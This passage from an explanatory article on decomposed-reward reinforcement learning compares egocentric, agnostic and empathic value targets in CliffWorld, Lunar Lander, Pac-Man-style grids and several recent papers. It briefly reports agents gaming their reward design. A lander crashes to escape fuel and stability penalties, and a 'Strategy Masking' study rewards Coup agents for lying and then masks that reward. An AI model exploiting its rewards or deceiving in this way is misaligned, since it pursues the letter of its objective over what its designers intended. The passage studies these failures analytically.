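- the smallest number of steps needed to collect all the fruit (with a minus sign, so that higher is better)
- the optimal discounted return
- the sum of the egocentric values of all the fruits
- the egocentric values of the fruits as separate outputs, one per possible position

With perfect predictions, the number of steps and the optimal return gave much better behaviour than the egocentric values. With networks trained on 1,000 examples, the order reversed. The number of steps was the hardest to learn, followed by the optimal return, the sum of egocentric values, and the separate egocentric values.

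The networks were trained on far less than 1% of the grid's more than one million possible states, so they had to generalize. The agent and a fruit can each be in 25 positions, so 625 numbers are enough to determine the egocentric total in every state. The optimal return can't be determined this simply, because moving one fruit can completely change the best order for visiting them all.

This result supports using a biased total when data is scarce. The networks received the positions of all the fruits, so the benefit didn't depend on giving each module a smaller state. The network that predicted only the egocentric sum also had an advantage, so part of the benefit came from the values being simpler rather than from splitting them up.

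However, performance fell sharply as the discount factor approached 1, which Laroche and colleagues attribute to attractors. The experiment also didn't include empathic values, or agnostic ones, which can be just as simple as egocentric values.

van Seijen and colleagues did compare egocentric and agnostic values in 2017, on their 10 by 10 grid with five fruits. They chose the best discount factor and step size for each method separately, so the egocentric modules didn't have to use a discount factor that caused deadlock. The modular agent still performed best with agnostic values. For an ordinary deep Q-network on the same task, learning the value of the random policy was worse than learning the optimal values.

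Agnostic planning suited that grid because nothing on it was dangerous. A module that evaluates random movement still gives higher values to squares closer to its fruit, and the agent only needs to know which way to go. Van Seijen and colleagues were surprised by how well this worked in navigation tasks.

Their 2017 modules for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man were also agnostic. Each estimated how soon a randomly moving player would reach a particular location. The agent's success at the game is therefore not evidence that egocentric values work well, although some later papers describe the architecture as egocentric.

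The agent was also timid, as expected under agnostic planning. It grew more afraid of the ghosts as training went on, and it struggled to finish levels when only a few pellets were left. Van Seijen and colleagues solved this by rescaling the combined value of the point-scoring modules to between 0 and 1 and reducing the weight on the ghosts. The last few pellets then counted for as much as a full maze of pellets had before. These changes were made to the arbitrator, and the modules still evaluated the random policy.

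### Pushing against a wall in CliffWorld

In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues compared drQ (their name for empathic planning), decomposed Sarsa and egocentric planning, giving every module the full state.

CliffWorld is a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and two treasures. The reward is −10 for falling off a cliff, 10 for gold, and 1 and 15 for the treasures. The episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The best policy is to go around and along the cliffs to the larger treasure. The agent had one module each for cliffs, gold, the monster and treasure, and the discount factor was 0.99. The modules were neural networks so simple that each amounted to a table with an entry for every square and action.

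Over five runs, drQ and decomposed Sarsa both learned the optimal policy, but the egocentric agent did not. Juozapaitis and colleagues also compared each module's learned values with the correct values for the agent's current policy. The errors shrank to nearly zero for drQ and decomposed Sarsa but stayed large for egocentric planning. Exploration caused little error in Sarsa's values here, even though the agent chose one action in ten at random.

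The egocentric agent got stuck in the square directly below a treasure, where it pushed against the wall to its right instead of moving up.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found the reason in the modules' separate values for that square. The treasure module gave similar values to all four actions. The gold module predicted extra reward for the three actions that didn't end the episode, because the agent could still collect the gold in the cliffs afterwards. But the treasure module's values were based on the agent taking the treasure on the next step. The total for hitting the wall therefore included both rewards, as it did on every later step.

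The high discount factor made this hard to avoid. Even if the treasure is the one worth 15, waiting a step lowers its module's value by only 0.15. The discounted value of a 10-point reward for gold exceeds 0.15 at any distance up to about 400 steps, so gold almost anywhere on the grid would keep the agent from ending the episode.

A lower discount factor might have freed the agent, as it did in Pac-Boy. But it would also have made the larger treasure, which lies at the end of a detour, harder to distinguish from the smaller one.

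The modules in CliffWorld had the full state, unlike those in Pac-Boy. The joint-policy methods met the main condition for their optimality results and found the optimum. The egocentric agent failed with the same information, so partial states can't have caused its failure. Juozapaitis and colleagues report getting similar results when they made the agent's movements partly random.

### A lander that prefers to crash

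Their second test, also from 2019, was Lunar Lander, a simulation where the agent must land a rocket. At each step it can fire the main, left or right engine, or do nothing. A safe landing gives a reward of 100 and a crash gives -100. Separate modules tracked these two rewards, the fuel used by the main and side engines, and four smaller rewards meant to guide learning, such as one for staying close to the landing pad.

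The agents trained with drQ and decomposed Sarsa learned to land safely every time or almost every time. The egocentric agent got steadily worse. It either flew up out of the frame or tipped over and fell.

Juozapaitis and colleagues examined a moment shortly before a crash when the agent chose to do nothing instead of firing the main engine. Its modules gave doing nothing a higher value because it avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. The researchers describe the agent as ending its life quickly to escape these penalties, and attribute this to training the modules separately.

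The mechanism behind the guard module's late warning may also have contributed. As long as some sequence of engine firings could still save the rocket, an egocentric crash module predicts little harm from doing nothing for one more step. Firing an engine uses fuel immediately, and the fuel module's estimates leave out any firing the agent will have to do later if it waits. Doing nothing can therefore score higher on each step until the crash is unavoidable.

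This test is less conclusive than CliffWorld because the egocentric modules also had a numerical problem. Some modules that could only receive penalties had learned large positive values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. It produced small positive values early in training, and the modules' targets then amplified them. A correctly trained egocentric module would never predict a positive return from penalties alone, so the egocentric bias can't explain those values. It is also unclear how much of the lander's behaviour those values caused.

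The drQ agent's values revealed a different problem. Near the landing pad, the agent chose to fire the main engine mostly because of the speed and distance modules, and the rewards for landing and crashing had hardly any influence. The agent landed well, but mainly by following rewards that its designers had added as hints.

### Which target action recent agents use

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Pac-Boy comparison in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence on all three kinds of planning still comes mainly from one small maze. CliffWorld and the fruit grids are also small. Experiments in these worlds show that the failures occur, but not how often they would occur in a large task or which method would do best there.

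Several recent papers train separate values for parts of a reward but use a shared target action. In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) train agents to play Coup, a card game in which players bluff about their cards. An agent earns 10 for winning and 1 each for lying successfully, catching an opponent's lie, and tricking an opponent into a wrong accusation. Each reward has its own set of values, and a "mask" sets the weight of each set in the total. The target action is the one with the highest masked total, so the planning in their main method is empathic.

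The mask is meant to change an agent's behaviour after training. Setting the weight for lying to zero removes lying as a goal, and a negative weight penalises it. Keane and colleagues report that this made agents more honest without reducing their ability to win.

That result is better than the theory guarantees. Values learned for one joint policy can be wrong after the weights change, as they were for the goal and guard modules. An agent trained with a reward for lying has learned its chances of winning as a player who bluffs, and changing the mask doesn't update those estimates. The accompanying convergence proof covers the masked total during training, but not the separate values of a reward with zero weight.

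Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, train robot arms to pick up and move objects. Their critic has one output for completing the task and another for grasping. They take this design from van Seijen and colleagues but don't use the egocentric target. Instead, both outputs estimate returns under the shared behaviour of two actors, one that moves the arm and one that opens and closes the gripper.

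Li and colleagues' method raised the success rate over an earlier method from 60% to 80% for placing a tennis ball, from 60% to 90% for a banana, and from 25% to 95% for moving a block in simulation. These gains can't be credited to the divided reward alone, because the method also changed how the arm and the gripper learn together.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* likewise evaluates every part of the reward under one given policy. *Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses several critics for different driving goals. Each critic's target combines a component specific to its goal with an overall one, so the critics don't learn independently.

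Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, use a target that falls between egocentric and empathic planning. Their agent has one module for rewards and one for punishments. They say that earlier methods of this type trained the two largely independently. In theirs, the reward module values the next state at

(1/η) log Σ p(a′) exp(η Q(s′, a′))

where the sum runs over the next actions, p(a′) is the probability that a policy learned from the punishment module would choose an action, and η (eta) sets how strongly the module favours its own best action. As η grows, the result approaches the module's own maximum over all actions that have some chance of being chosen. As η approaches zero, it becomes the average under the other module's policy.

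For example, suppose grabbing a prize is worth 12 and retreating is worth 0, and the punishment module's policy would grab only 1% of the time. An egocentric module would value this state at 12. The formula gives about 7.4 if η is 1 and 0.2 if η is 0.1. So a module's prediction falls when the other module's policy is unlikely to grab, but how far it falls depends on η, which the designer chooses.

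The punishment module's value estimate leans towards the worst next action, weighted by how likely the reward module's policy is to take it, whereas the guard module in the earlier example leans towards the best. If the reward module's policy nearly always takes a prize that comes with a penalty of 10, the punishment module values the state at close to −10, so the penalty lowers its values one step earlier than it would in an egocentric module. The drawback is excessive caution. With η set to 1, a 1% chance of a penalty of 10 produces a value of about −5.4, although the average loss is only 0.1.

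Wang and Uchibe tested their method in a grid world and in simulated robot navigation. They report safer behaviour and more stable learning than with three other methods, including an earlier reward-punishment agent, while task performance remained competitive. Their arbitrator mixes the two modules' policies instead of adding their values, so the results don't directly test the bias in summed values.

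*FAST-Q* (Agrawal and Pareek, 2025) describes an online gaming company's system for recommending challenges to people who play rummy for money. The system divides its values between three goals: time spent playing, interest in the challenge, and how soon the player returns. The developers started training with a discount factor of 0.1 and raised it in steps but couldn't get past 0.7, which they describe as a downside of dividing the values. This limit might look like another case of egocentric bias.

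FAST-Q's update rule doesn't support a link to the egocentric bias. FAST-Q learns a single value for each action, with a single maximum in its target, and then splits that value into shares. The goals don't have separate maxima whose sum could inflate the total.

How it chooses the shares may better explain the difficulty. Training pushes each goal's share of the long-term value towards that goal's immediate reward, and a fourth share absorbs the rest. If rewards are steady, the long-term value is about 3.3 times the immediate reward with a discount factor of 0.7, and 10 times with 0.9. The two parts of the training objective therefore become harder to satisfy together as the discount factor rises, even if the three goals never conflict.
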